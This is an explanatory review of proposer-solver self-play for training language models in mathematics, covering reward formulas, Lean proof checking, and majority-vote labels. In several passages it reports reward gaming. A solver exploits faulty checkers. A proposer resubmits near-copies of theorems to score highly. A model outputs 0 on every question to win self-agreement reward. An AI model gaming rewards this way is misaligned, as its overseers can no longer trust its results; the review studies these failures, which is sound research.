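# Proposer-solver self-play in mathematics: can models that set each other problems surpass people, and how long will it take?

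## What is proposer-solver self-play, and why might it carry mathematics past human level?

Proposer-solver self-play trains language models, the systems behind chatbots, on problems that a model writes. One model, the proposer, writes the problems. Another, the solver, attempts them and learns from its correct attempts. The two may be copies of one model with different instructions. The solver's results guide which problems the proposer writes, so the problems should get harder as the solver improves. Many papers call the proposer a "conjecturer" or "challenger" and the solver a "prover".

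Self-play is training in which a system learns from tasks or opponents it generates itself. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traces the version with two unequal roles to experiments in 2017 and 2018, in which a proposer set goals for a solver in navigation and control tasks. Researchers have since tried it with language models on programming, tool use and mathematics. Mathematics is the most attractive because a computer can check a proof that no person has seen. A model that sets its own problems could in principle keep learning after it has learned from everything people have written.

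### Running out of problems

Reinforcement learning is training that makes a model's higher-scoring outputs more likely. In mathematics, a program can often do the scoring. *Parrots No More* (Balsinde, 2025), a summary of a talk by the Princeton computer scientist Sanjeev Arora, describes the method. Researchers collect a large bank of questions of mixed difficulty whose answers a computer can grade, let the model try each one several times, and train it further on its correct attempts. Nobody has to show the model a worked solution. If the model solves a problem in two of eight attempts, training makes the reasoning in those two more likely, and on the next pass it may succeed four times.

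The method needs problems within a fairly narrow range of difficulty. A model learns little from a problem it always solves, and a problem it never solves yields no correct attempt to train on. *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025), a paper on a self-play system for proving theorems, reports that at one stage of ordinary training on a fixed set of statements, only 131 of 2.5 million attempted proofs of the still-unproved statements were correct, so nearly all the computing spent on those attempts taught the model nothing.

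More computing does not fix this, because the problem set limits what the model can learn. Dong and Ma argue that a model is unlikely to learn college-level techniques from high-school problems, or to solve open problems by practising on graduate-level ones. There are also too few published open problems to train on. And if grading compares the model's final answer with a known one, training can't include problems that are beyond people, because nobody knows the answers.

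### What board games had that mathematics lacked

Board games got round the shortage of human material completely. AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe. A neural network looks at a position and produces two things: a probability for each move, **p**, and an estimate v of how the game will end. A search through possible continuations uses both and returns better move probabilities, **π**. The program picks moves for both sides in this way until the game is over, and the rules then give the result z, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. Training adjusts the network to reduce

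(z − v)² − **π** · log **p**,

plus a small term that keeps its weights from growing too large. The left part pulls the estimate toward the real result, and the right part pulls the network's move probabilities toward those that the search found. The updated network then plays the next games.

AlphaZero started from random play. It surpassed Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training, and Elmo, a champion shogi program, in under two. These times were short partly because 5,000 specialised chips were generating games throughout. The fully trained program lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish.

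AlphaZero played against itself, so its opponent was always as strong as it was and improved whenever it did. No one had to prepare a series of progressively stronger opponents. This way of generating difficulty is the part that matters for mathematics.

Mathematics has one half of this arrangement, because a machine can enforce its rules. Lean is a programming language and proof checker in which people write both theorems and proofs. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. Lean stores a proof as data called a "proof term", which encodes the whole argument from axioms to conclusion. For the theorem "if P and Q, then Q and P", the term is a small function that takes a proof of P and a proof of Q and returns them in the opposite order. People rarely write such terms by hand. Instead, they write commands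 called tactics, each of which moves the proof forward a step, and they draw on Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and proved theorems. A core program called the kernel then checks the finished term in the same way whether a person or a model wrote the proof. Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended.

The missing half is the opponent. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022), a post about an early language-model prover for Lean, stated the obstacle: a prover has no opponent, only a collection of statements that it has to prove. If a statement is far too hard, nothing in the setup supplies an easier one to start with. (The post named a second difficulty, that a proof step can be any of infinitely many expressions where a chess move comes from a short list. Sampling steps from a language model largely dealt with that one.)

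In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI argued that self-play in games had been providing a curriculum. To provide one for mathematics, they gathered statements of widely varying difficulty, without proofs, and retrained their prover on each new batch of proofs it found, so that it could work up to harder problems. After eight rounds it proved 41.2% of the problems in miniF2F, a collection of competition problems in formal language, compared with a previous best of 29.3%. Later systems have scored much higher, but the paper's conclusion has held up better than its score. It suggested that continuous self-improvement in formal mathematics might reduce to generating such sets of statements. The team had done part of this work by hand, and expected that specialised generators or machine translation from ordinary mathematics could take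 over.

AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero for mathematics, took the translation route. Hubert and colleagues faced a slightly different form of the obstacle. In chess, play alone can reach every other position from the one starting position, but mathematics has no such starting point. So they used a language model to turn about one million problems in ordinary language into some 80 million formal ones, each a separate starting point. Bad translations did little harm, because each was still a definite statement that the system could try to prove or disprove. But the supply still began with problems that people had written, and a proposer is an attempt to remove or at least reduce that dependence.

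### One round of the loop

Designs differ in detail, but a round usually runs as follows.

1. The proposer receives some starting material and writes a new problem. In Dong and Ma's system the material is a theorem with its proof, plus a lemma that the proof uses. Bailey and colleagues instead give the proposer a problem that the solver has not yet cracked and ask for a related but simpler one.
2. A filter removes duplicates and malformed problems. Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Propose, Solve, Verify*, who work on provably correct computer code and not on mathematics, also check at this point that each problem sets out a valid requirement.
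3. The solver makes several independent attempts at every problem that survives. Bailey and colleagues use eight.
4. A checker marks each attempt right or wrong. The share it marks right is the pass rate, p.
5. Both roles receive their reward. The solver trains on its correct attempts, often only on those for problems with a pass rate of one half or less. The proposer earns most for problems that the solver can manage, but only sometimes; the exact formula varies from paper to paper.
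6. The updated models begin the next round. Dong and Ma ran more than 50 rounds, Bailey and colleagues 200.

*CompassPlay* (2026), one of the newest versions, scores the proposer differently but keeps this basic structure. It treats a problem as eligible only if the solver got it right at least once and wrong at least once.

Nearly every design gives the proposer no reward when the solver never succeeds (p = 0). An unsolved problem might be deep, false or gibberish, and a proof checker cannot distinguish these cases. If unsolved problems earned a reward, the proposer could collect it most easily by writing nonsense. Unlike a chess player, who gains when the opponent loses, the proposer gains only if the solver sometimes succeeds. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) therefore describes the roles as unequal but cooperative. The proposer is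 closer to a tutor than to a rival, and this can have a large effect on the supply of usable problems. In Dong and Ma's system, for example, the solver proved at least 47% of the statements that the proposer wrote.

Self-play depends on marking the solver's answers correctly. Wilf and colleagues point out that a solver can exploit a faulty checker, and the errors then affect both the solver's training and the choice of the next problems. Where no proof checker is available, some systems treat the solver's most frequent answer as the correct one, which is much less reliable.

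### The case for going past people

No step in the loop requires a person who knows the answer. The proposer can write problems that it cannot solve, just as anyone can ask whether an equation has a solution in whole numbers without knowing how to find out. The checker can also verify a proof that it could not have found. Bailey and colleagues accept that for such systems, "in principle, nothing bounds their learning", but they add that real systems have tended to plateau.

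Jacob Hilton, who works on theoretical AI alignment, made this argument explicit in his 2025 essay *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*. He observes that superhuman AI took relatively little research effort in areas such as board games and video games, where success was easy to measure automatically. Success in mathematics can be measured this way too. But surpassing people requires verifying solutions that people could not have produced, so a fixed set of human problems and answers cannot be enough. Hilton thinks that adding two further ingredients, at sufficient scale, would be enough.

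Proposer-solver self-play needs a way to generate problems automatically. The problems must cover most of the mathematics that people care about and increase in difficulty gradually enough to form a good curriculum. Hilton guessed that the language models of 2025, with careful prompting or further training, might already manage this. Self-play also needs reliable translation from informal to formal mathematics, so that the solver cannot win rewards with arguments that merely look right. Hilton doubts that purely informal checking can keep up with a superhuman solver, and equally doubts that a purely formal system can capture mathematicians' sense of which problems are interesting. Translation would combine formal checking with that informal judgment. Hilton regards it as basically a coding problem, laborious for people and well suited to AI.

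Polu and colleagues had named almost the same two things three years earlier. Hilton claimed only that they would matter more as models approached and passed human level, not that they explained the mathematical ability of models at the time.

One commenter on the essay disputed the need for translation, arguing that AI might simply become very good at checking informal proofs, which is mostly how human mathematics has advanced. Hilton agreed that this was possible in principle, and that formalization had probably not driven the gold-medal results at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. But Hilton thought those results probably still relied on known answers or reference solutions, which run out beyond human level. Whether informal checking can replace them there is an empirical question, and Hilton did not claim much confidence about the answer.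 The argument seems weaker on exploration and curricula. Hilton counts these among the bottlenecks that "tend to be more surmountable" than supervision, but the evidence for that comes largely from games, where self-play supplies the curriculum automatically.

In the abstract of a Harvard lecture, *How could a Superhuman AI mathematician come about?*, Arora (2026) asks whether AI can exceed the experts who provided its training data. Arora examines a broader "hypothesis of AI self-improvement", in which models improve through training data they generate, reinforcement learning, and reasoning that uses tools and formal checking. This could involve a separate proposer, but a model can also improve by training on a bank of human questions. Arora expects AI to supply questions as well. Skuse, in *When the Stochastic Parrot Spoke for Itself… and Flew Away*, reports Arora's remark at a 2025 meeting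 in Heidelberg that "the AI itself can generate very good questions", with Lean to keep it on track.

Arora's abstract for the Heidelberg talk, *Will There Be a Superhuman AI Mathematician?*, identifies two beliefs behind most scepticism. One is that human training data limits what a model can do. This belief now looks less plausible. In a *Nature* feature, Castelvecchi (2026) quotes the OpenAI mathematician Sébastien Bubeck recalling that only a year earlier, people had suspected a fundamental obstruction of this kind. By the time of the feature, mathematicians were seeing models make surprising connections between subfields.

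The other belief appeals to mathematical logic. Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent system of axioms of the relevant kind can settle every mathematical question, and later work on computation showed that some problems cannot be solved by any general method and that others may take impossibly long. In Skuse's account, Arora replies that these results prevent a machine from solving all of mathematics, but that it can surpass people without doing so. People have proved only a small part of what is provable. This reply answers the logical objection but leaves open whether any particular training loop will surpass people, and Arora acknowledges "important hurdles" in the Harvard abstract.

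### Three things "superhuman" can mean

According to Mols (2025), in *The path to a superhuman AI mathematician*, Arora calls an AI mathematician superhuman if it "can prove more theorems than humans have". As a plain count, this standard is too easy to meet, because a program could pass the human total by proving true statements about ever longer sums, none of which a mathematician would read. Skuse quotes a stricter wording, in which the machine's theorems would be "strictly more than the set" that people have proved. That standard is very hard to meet if it means proving everything people have proved and more.

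Chen and Li state the difficulty mathematically. They treat all theorems as points in a network and link two of them when every prover of a given kind has nearly the same chance of proving each. The proposer moves at random from theorems that the solver can prove to their neighbours. Suppose that every finite group of theorems A has enough links leading out of it that κ·|∂A| ≥ deg(A), where |∂A| is the number of links that leave the group, deg(A) is the sum of the number of links at each member, and κ is a fixed positive number. Then, given some assumptions about how well training generalises, the number of theorems that the solver can prove grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Nobody knows whether real mathematics is so well connected. Chen and Li also stress that even if these conditions hold, the growth may consist of closely related and unimportant statements, such as increasingly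 complicated arithmetic.

Proving given statements is one of three abilities worth separating, and it is the one the loop trains directly. Hilton's definition of a "vastly superhuman" system concerns this ability too. Such a system would return a formal proof or disproof within a couple of hours for any problem where a human mathematician could have found an informal proof in, say, ten years.

Another of Hilton's commenters had the impression from mathematicians that the bottleneck is often deciding what to prove. The loop trains a proposer, but it rewards problems for being useful to one particular solver at one moment, so a dull inequality of the right difficulty can score higher than a beautiful conjecture that the solver cannot make progress on.

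Building theories means finding definitions and concepts that make a subject intelligible and raise new questions. Bessis argues in *The fall of the theorem economy* that the hard work often lies in making sense of results that already exist. AlphaProof worked on competition problems within a fixed library of concepts, and Hubert and colleagues call the move to theory building, in which the library keeps growing, particularly challenging. The proposers described here write new statements using concepts that people have already supplied, so they do not attempt theory building either.

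## How is a model rewarded for setting a useful problem?

No one can tell in advance what a problem will teach a solver. Most systems therefore base the proposer's reward on how often the solver gets the problem right, which is easier to measure. The argument for this measure is based on how the solver learns.

Many self-play systems train the solver by comparing its attempts at a problem with one another. A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, use for both roles. Each attempt i gets a score rᵢ, here 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and then an "advantage":

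Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group average) / (group standard deviation + ε)

The ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. If one attempt in eight is right, it gets an advantage of about +2.6 and each wrong attempt gets about −0.4. If four are right, the advantages are +1 and −1. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the scores do not change the model. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) calls this the "zero advantage trap" in its title.

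A solver may still be able to learn a lot from a problem it never gets right, but not by comparing the scores of its attempts. Other kinds of training sometimes work. In *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026), a model learned from its own written reflections on failed attempts. It practised on single programming tasks that it had failed 64 times out of 64. After 40 updates, it solved one of them 1.75% of the time and another 3.29%.

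### Three formulas for difficulty

A simple measure of how much the scores vary is p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. It is zero when the solver always or never succeeds, and it peaks at 0.25 when p is one half. Huang and colleagues draw on earlier theoretical work to argue that such problems are the best to train on. The distance between the current solver and an ideal one, measured by a quantity called KL divergence, is at least

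p(1 − p) / (2β²),

where β is a fixed training setting. This is weaker support than it may appear, because the formula is only a lower bound. At p = 0 it guarantees a distance of at least zero, which is no information at all, and a solver that always fails is clearly far from ideal.

Three systems from 2025 turned the idea into a reward for the proposer, each in a different way.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses one model as both proposer and solver. The proposer writes tasks about short Python programs, and running the program shows whether an answer is right. The proposer's reward for a task is 1 − p, where p is the fraction of the solver's attempts that are correct, except that the reward is 0 if every attempt fails.

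R-Zero works on mathematics questions and has no checker, so it uses the solver's most frequent answer as the label. Let q be the share of attempts that agree with this majority-vote label. Before any penalty, the proposer earns 1 − 2|q − ½|, which peaks at 1 when half the attempts agree and falls linearly on either side.

*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) also uses majority votes for arithmetic and algebra, but gives the proposer an all-or-nothing reward of 1 if the solver's answers partly agree and 0 if they all agree or all differ. For programming, the proposer writes five tests along with each problem and gets 1 if the solver's program passes some but not all of them.

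Suppose a proposer writes four problems and the solver attempts each eight times. The table shows the reward each formula gives if a perfect checker supplies the true pass rate, so q equals p.

| Correct attempts | p | p(1 − p) | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | Self-Questioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.109 | 0.875 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
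| 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Absolute Zero's formula gives a higher reward for the problem that the solver got right once. R-Zero's gives a higher reward for the problem with four successes. So does p(1 − p), but R-Zero's reward drops faster on either side of one half. The Self-Questioning reward is the same for both problems.

Eight attempts give only a rough estimate of p, the true pass rate. Averaged over many such estimates, Absolute Zero's reward is 1 − p − (1 − p)⁸, which is highest when p is about 26%. With 32 attempts, the peak moves down to about 11%. The number of attempts therefore affects how hard the most highly rewarded problems are, as well as how much computing is needed.

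The two systems that rely on majority votes never see p at all, and this matters most for the problem with no correct attempts. If its eight wrong answers all differ, q is 1/8 and R-Zero's formula gives 0.25. If four of them happen to be the same wrong answer, q is ½ and the proposer earns the maximum of 1, for a problem that the solver cannot do and with a label that is false. When one attempt is right and the other seven share a wrong answer, training even makes the correct attempt less likely. (The Self-Questioning paper is also inconsistent about eight different answers. Its description gives them no reward, but its printed formula gives 1, because the most frequent answer always matches at least itself.)

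### Repeated, trivial and malformed problems

All three formulas give no reward for a problem that the solver always gets right, which includes most trivial problems. But they don't stop a proposer from repeating the same good problem or writing one with a missing condition.

Zhao and colleagues could leave much of the checking to Python. Each task in their system consists of a program, an input and an output. The solver sees two of these and works out the third, or reconstructs the program from a description and several examples. Before accepting a task, the system checks that the program finishes without an error, returns something, gives the same output when run again, and uses no software package from a list of risky ones. A proposal that fails these checks gets a reward of −1, while an unsolvable task gets 0. To encourage variety, the prompt shows the proposer some past tasks and asks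 for a different one. Replacing these past tasks with a fixed prompt lowered the average mathematics score by about five points.

R-Zero has no program to run, so its checks are cruder. A question without the required opening and closing markers earns nothing. The system then groups questions in a batch that have similar wording, and subtracts from each question's reward its group's share of the batch. If 32 questions in a batch of 128 are near-copies, each loses 0.25. Finally, of 8,000 candidate questions, the solver trains only on those where between three and seven of its ten answers agree. Huang and colleagues point out that this also removes many ambiguous questions, since the solver's answers to them tend to vary widely. It can't remove them all, because a question with two natural readings may split the answers evenly and look ideal.

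They tested both safeguards by removing them. Without the repetition penalty, the average mathematics score after one round fell from 48.1 to 45.8. Without the filter, it fell only to 47.4, but the average on general reasoning tests dropped by about six points.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no safeguard to ensure that questions are reasonable or interesting. They relied mainly on the wording of the prompt and on having the model write problems one at a time during training. When the model instead wrote 6,400 arithmetic problems in advance, with instructions to vary the difficulty, the problems were less varied and the solver learned less.

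### Hard problems that teach little

Suppose a solver solves each of two problems half the time. One is a long multiplication in which it sometimes drops a digit, and the other needs a proof by induction that it sometimes fails to find. Every formula above gives the two problems the same reward. If the aim is to prove theorems, the induction problem is probably much more useful.

The experiments suggest that this weakness is practical as well as theoretical. Zhao and colleagues found that training the proposer added only 1.4 points to their overall average, compared with training only the solver. In R-Zero, the corresponding gain in mathematics was 3.7 points. *CompassPlay*, which reran the Absolute Zero design, found that the difficulty reward raised the coding average from 55.0% to 56.9% but did not improve mathematics, which averaged 47.7% with the reward and 48.0% when only the solver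 was trained. The comparison is rough because there was only one solver-only run, but a proposer that found the most instructive problems should have improved the mathematics score.

*MagicBeanStalk* tests usefulness and difficulty separately. Its models break a hard problem into smaller ones, and the breakdown counts as effective if at least one solver is more accurate on the original when shown the smaller problems with worked solutions. A finished problem must also be the right difficulty for training.

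### Training on the problems to see if they help

The most direct way to find out whether problems are useful is to train a solver on them and measure the result. *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called SOAR that does this. The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, and competition problems that it had failed to solve in 128 attempts each. The MATH collection supplied 719 of these problems and the HARP collection supplied 1,428. Half of each set was used for training and half for testing.

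In each round the proposer writes four sets of 64 problems, with answers. For each set, the system makes four copies of the solver, trains them on the set for ten short steps, and tests them on 64 of the hard problems. The reward for a set X is

R(X) = accuracy after training on X − accuracy before,

averaged over the four copies because a single short training run is so noisy. All 64 problems in the set share this reward. The system then discards the copies, unless recent rewards have averaged more than one percentage point, in which case one of the improved copies becomes the new starting solver. The proposer has to help this better solver in turn. It never sees the hard problems, only the rewards.

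To test the trained proposers, the researchers took 128 problems from each and trained new solvers on these together with the hard problems. For comparison, they trained other proposers the same way but with the same difficulty reward as Absolute Zero, which is 1 − p for any problem solved at least once. The table gives the percentage of unseen hard problems that the solvers got right at least once in 32 attempts.

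| Training material | MATH | HARP |
|---|---|---|
| Hard problems only | 9.6 | 8.2 |
| With 128 problems from difficulty-rewarded proposers | 14.1 | 9.6 |
| With 128 problems from SOAR proposers | 19.1 | 11.2 |
| With 128 real MATH problems | 21.8 | 11.9 |

SOAR's problems came close to human ones here, and more computing alone did not have the same effect, as quadrupling the number of attempts at the hard MATH problems raised the first figure only to 12.4. But the results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation on MATH of 7.5 points for the difficulty reward and 3.7 for SOAR. SOAR's advantage also depended on which collection its proposers were trained for. On a third collection, OlympiadBench, problems from the proposers trained for MATH did no better than problems from difficulty-rewarded proposers (9.0 against 9.1), while problems from the proposers trained for HARP reached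 11.1. The solvers also remained weak, with success on a single attempt at a hard MATH problem rising from 0.5% to 1.6%.

The difficulty reward did badly partly because it was unreliable. One of the three proposers trained with it wrote problems that produced little or no progress on any of the collections. The problems from these proposers also covered a narrow range of material. The estimated number of distinct concepts in a set of 128 problems was 10.8 for them, compared with 34.9 for the untrained model and 32.0 and 34.7 for the SOAR proposers.

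The SOAR proposers' problems taught more than those from the difficulty-rewarded proposers, even though fewer of them came with correct answers. When Sundaram and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judge the problems, it rated the supplied answer correct for only 36.5% of the SOAR problems, compared with 55.5% of the others. The researchers conclude that clear and varied questions matter more than correct answers for a model that is stuck. The results fit that conclusion, but the two sets differed in several ways at once, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of wrong answers. It would also be risky to extend the conclusion to a strong solver, because learning mistakes could harm it more.

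The trained proposer was no better than the original model at solving the hard problems. This supports a claim the method depends on, that a model can set useful exercises for a problem it can't solve.

SOAR's drawback is that it needs a lot of compute. Each round takes 16 separate training runs just to calculate four rewards. A full run used 32 high-end GPUs for 48 to 60 hours, or roughly 1,500 to 1,900 GPU-hours, for a model that is tiny by current standards.

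### Predicting the benefit from a single step

*CompassPlay* tries to predict the benefit of training on a problem without doing the training. Training on a worked solution changes the model's internal numbers in a direction that makes the solution more likely, given by the gradient. *CompassPlay* calculates one gradient, g, for a proposed problem with a verified solution, and another, g_ref, for a set of reference problems that represent what the solver should become good at. If the two gradients point the same way, practising the new problem should also help with the reference problems.

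More exactly, let L_ref(θ) be the solver's error on the reference solutions when its internal numbers are θ. A small training step of size η on the new problem reduces that error by

L_ref(θ) − L_ref(θ − ηg) ≈ η ⟨g, g_ref⟩,

where ⟨g, g_ref⟩ is the inner product of the two gradients. The inner product also grows when g is simply large, so a proposer could raise it without writing more relevant problems. The reward therefore keeps only the angle:

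reward = ⟨g, g_ref⟩ / (‖g‖ ‖g_ref‖)

This is the cosine of the angle between the gradients. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. In two runs that differed only in this choice, the one using the cosine scored 2.3 points higher on coding and 3.0 points higher on mathematics than the one using the inner product. Difficulty only determines whether a problem is eligible, which requires a mix of right and wrong attempts.

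The first experiment used the Absolute Zero setting, with a seven-billion-parameter coding model that writes and solves programming tasks. The reference set was 32 mathematics problems with solutions, which the proposer never saw. Averaged over three runs, CompassPlay scored 58.4% on coding tests and 50.4% on mathematics, compared with 56.9% and 47.7% for the difficulty reward. It led on all eight tests. The solver practised only on code, but the reward was steering it toward mathematics, which makes the mathematics result less surprising. The mathematics score also varied between runs by about as much as the gain.

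Calculating the gradients lengthened a training step from 163 to 222 seconds, so a full run of 200 steps took 95 GPU-hours instead of 71. CompassPlay's advantage is smaller when the two methods are compared for the same GPU time. They were nearly equal after 60 GPU-hours, and after 69 GPU-hours CompassPlay led by about one point on coding and less than one on mathematics. Most of its final lead came from improvement after the shorter run had finished.

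The same paper also tested SOAR, which used 109 GPU-hours for just 20 rounds and left the model worse than at the start. This is weak evidence about SOAR as its inventors ran it, because the CompassPlay team had no public code to use. They rebuilt SOAR with five changes to the original method and ran it once, for a tenth as many rounds. The comparison of compute is more informative. SOAR's rewards took between two and four different values for 256 problems in each round, whereas CompassPlay gives every eligible problem its own score.

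The second experiment moved to theorem proving in Lean, with 3,323 target theorems. The proposer received a theorem that the solver had already proved and wrote a new one, and the gradient of the old theorem's proof served as the reference. This left a loophole, because the surest way to match a theorem's gradient is to submit the theorem again. By round 75, 96% of the eligible problems were close copies. A check at round 39 had found that 77.5% were identical to the original apart from the names.

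The remedy was to multiply the reward by 1 − J, where J is the share of symbols and words that the new and old statements have in common, so an exact copy earns nothing. Copying fell below 0.5%, and the solver reached the difficulty reward's final total in 93 rounds instead of 150, which cut GPU-hours by 40%, from 4,652 to 2,787. The final totals were close, at 2,031 theorems against 2,010, with one run of each method. Rewarding novelty alone did worse than rewarding difficulty, so the gradients were helping.

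SOAR and CompassPlay improve on difficulty as a reward by adding a target, which someone has to choose. SOAR needs hard problems with known answers, and the coding version of CompassPlay needs problems with full solutions. People have written plenty of both at competition level, but the answers run out at the edge of what people know. CompassPlay's Lean version avoids this by using the solver's own proofs as its reference, but this steers the proposer toward mathematics that the solver can already do.

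## How much do models gain when no proof checker marks the answers?

Every reward in the previous section depends on something marking the solver's answers. Lean does this for formal proofs, but questions in ordinary language need a substitute. Self-play systems have used three: a vote among the solver's own answers, a program that runs code, and answers taken from documents. Each has raised test scores, usually by 2 to 15 percentage points, but it is less clear how much of that gain is new ability.

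### Voting on simple problems

Chen and colleagues tried majority voting on very simple mathematics. They used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba with three billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The model wrote arithmetic or algebra problems and answered each one four times. Its most frequent answer was treated as correct, and training made attempts that reached that answer more likely. For programming, they used a coding version of the model and replaced the vote with tests written by the proposer.

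The table gives the percentage of test problems solved. In the "format only" runs, the solver received its reward for any answer in the expected form, whether or not it was right.

| Test | Before | Format only | Proposer never trained | Full self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit multiplication | 79.1 | 82.6 | 93.4 | 94.8 |
| Linear equations | 44.0 | 55.3 | 56.3 | 60.0 |
| Programming (Codeforces) | 32.0 | – | 34.3 | 39.1 |

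Format alone accounts for 11 of the 16 points gained on equations, but for fewer than 4 of the 16 on multiplication. So the model did get better at multiplying, though calculators already do this perfectly. The results also slightly overstate the method's gains, because Chen and colleagues report the best test score each run reached during 100 training steps, and nobody would know when to stop training without the test answers.

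One of their examples shows how voting could go wrong. By step 20 the proposer was writing problems like 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. The solver dropped the fraction from 384 ÷ 104 and answered 235, when the true value is about 235.69. If most of its attempts drop the fraction too, the solver is rewarded for the wrong answer.

### R-Zero over several rounds

R-Zero applies voting to a wider range of mathematics. Huang and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a model trained on a large body of text but not further trained to answer questions. They averaged its scores on seven tests, ranging in difficulty from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, to the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American high-school competition.

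The average rose from 42.58 to 48.06 after one round, 48.44 after two and 49.07 after three. The first round accounted for 5.48 points of the reported 6.49-point gain. A fourth round lowered the score to 46.52.

The starting figure is doubtful because the seven scores listed for the untrained model average 39.5, which would make the gain about 9.6 points. Either way, the gain is very uneven. The GSM8K score rose from 72.6 to 92.1, while the AIME 2025 score fell from 6.2 to 4.3. Practice on questions from an untrained proposer had already raised the GSM8K score to 87.9. Such a large gain from unselective practice suggests that the model was mostly learning to finish and present solutions it could already nearly produce.

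Two other teams have rerun R-Zero on the same model with the same seven tests: Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) in *SPICE*, and Deng, Wang and Wang (2026) in *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization*. The averages below for Liu and colleagues come from their individual test scores.

| Team | Before | After R-Zero | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 42.6 | 49.1 | 6.5 |
| Liu and colleagues | 40.3 | 45.0 | 4.7 |
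| Deng and colleagues | 43.6 | 45.9 | 2.3 |

Deng and colleagues measured 81.9 on GSM8K for the same untrained model that the other teams measured at 72.6, so the difference must come from how the teams prompted it and graded its answers. This nine-point difference is larger than any of the three average gains. In their rerun, the method did better on the eight-billion-parameter model, which rose from 44.1 to 52.9.

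The rerun by Deng and colleagues also casts doubt on the value of training the proposer. Huang and colleagues had found that training it added 3.7 points. In the rerun, it added 0.3 points at four billion parameters and 1.1 at eight billion, even though R-Zero drew on a larger pool of questions in those runs. On OctoThinker-3B, a model derived from Meta's Llama, the untrained proposer did better by 1.6 points.

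Meanwhile the labels got worse. Huang and colleagues asked two stronger models, GPT-4o and Gemini, to check samples of them.

| Round | Labels correct according to GPT-4o (%) | Labels correct according to Gemini (%) | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.0 | 71.0 | 48.1 |
| 2 | 69.0 | 56.2 | 48.4 |
| 3 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.1 |
| 4 | – | 42.2 | 46.5 |

The two judges disagree by 8 to 14 points, so neither column is exact, but both fall steeply. The questions were getting harder, as the solver from round 1 answered 59% of that round's questions correctly but 47% of those from round 3. If Gemini's count is right, more than half the labels were wrong in the round with the best score. When a single model played both roles, a third of its labels were right by round 3, and its score fell in every round after the first.

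### How a wrong answer wins the vote

Suppose a solver attempts a question 100 times. It gives the right answer 40 times, one particular wrong answer 45 times, and 15 other wrong answers once each. The most common answer becomes the label, so the 45 attempts that gave it score 1 and the 40 correct attempts score 0. Those 85 scores are wrong, and only the other 15 attempts, which also score 0, are marked correctly.

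Under the training rule described earlier, each of the 45 wrong attempts gets an advantage of about +1.1, and each correct attempt gets about −0.9. Training therefore makes the popular mistake more common and the right answer rarer. R-Zero's safeguards don't catch such a question, because 45% agreement is well inside the range its filter accepts and gives the proposer a reward of 0.9 out of a possible 1.

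More votes make this worse. With ten votes, the right answer still comes out ahead by luck about 36% of the time. With 100 votes this falls to about 28%, and with 1,000 to about 4%. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, describe the general pattern. They separate bad luck in a small sample of votes from a mistake that the model really does prefer. For a question with two possible answers, let the chance of a correct attempt be ½ − γ, with γ above zero. The chance that m votes produce the wrong label is then at least

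1 − e^(−2mγ²),

which approaches certainty as m grows. Extra votes remove only the luck. Without outside help, a confident wrong majority generally looks the same as a confident right one.

In the worst case, the solver learns to agree with itself and ignore the question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, a 2026 paper, describes a three-billion-parameter model trained on science questions and rewarded for matching the majority of its own answers. By step 846, it was answering 0 to very different questions. Its written reasoning still reached the right result, such as 68.4 grams of sucrose, but it gave 0 as its final answer and earned full reward because every attempt agreed.

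### Why wrong labels often do little harm

Given all this, it is surprising that R-Zero improved for three rounds. One reason is that even when the label is wrong, any wrong answer that differs from it is still correctly marked wrong. *TR-ICRL* (2026) reports that on the AIME 2024 problems only 16.6% of a model's vote labels were right, but 71.7% of the resulting rewards were. That method puts the rewards in the prompt instead of retraining the model, but the arithmetic is the same. In the example above, by contrast, 45 of the 60 wrong attempts give the same answer, so the vote rewards most of them.

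The other part is that each training step adds up the adjustments from a whole batch of questions, as Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) point out in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. They found that a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in how the model answers it. The effect of errors depends on whether those from different questions push the model in the same direction.

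They express this as follows. Let ε be the share of questions with a wrong label. Let ρₑ measure how closely the errors on different questions align, and ρ_g how closely the correct adjustments align. Finally, let sₑ and s_g be the typical sizes of the errors and the correct adjustments. In a large batch, the misdirected part of the update, relative to the correct update, settles at

ε · (sₑ / s_g) · √(ρₑ / ρ_g).

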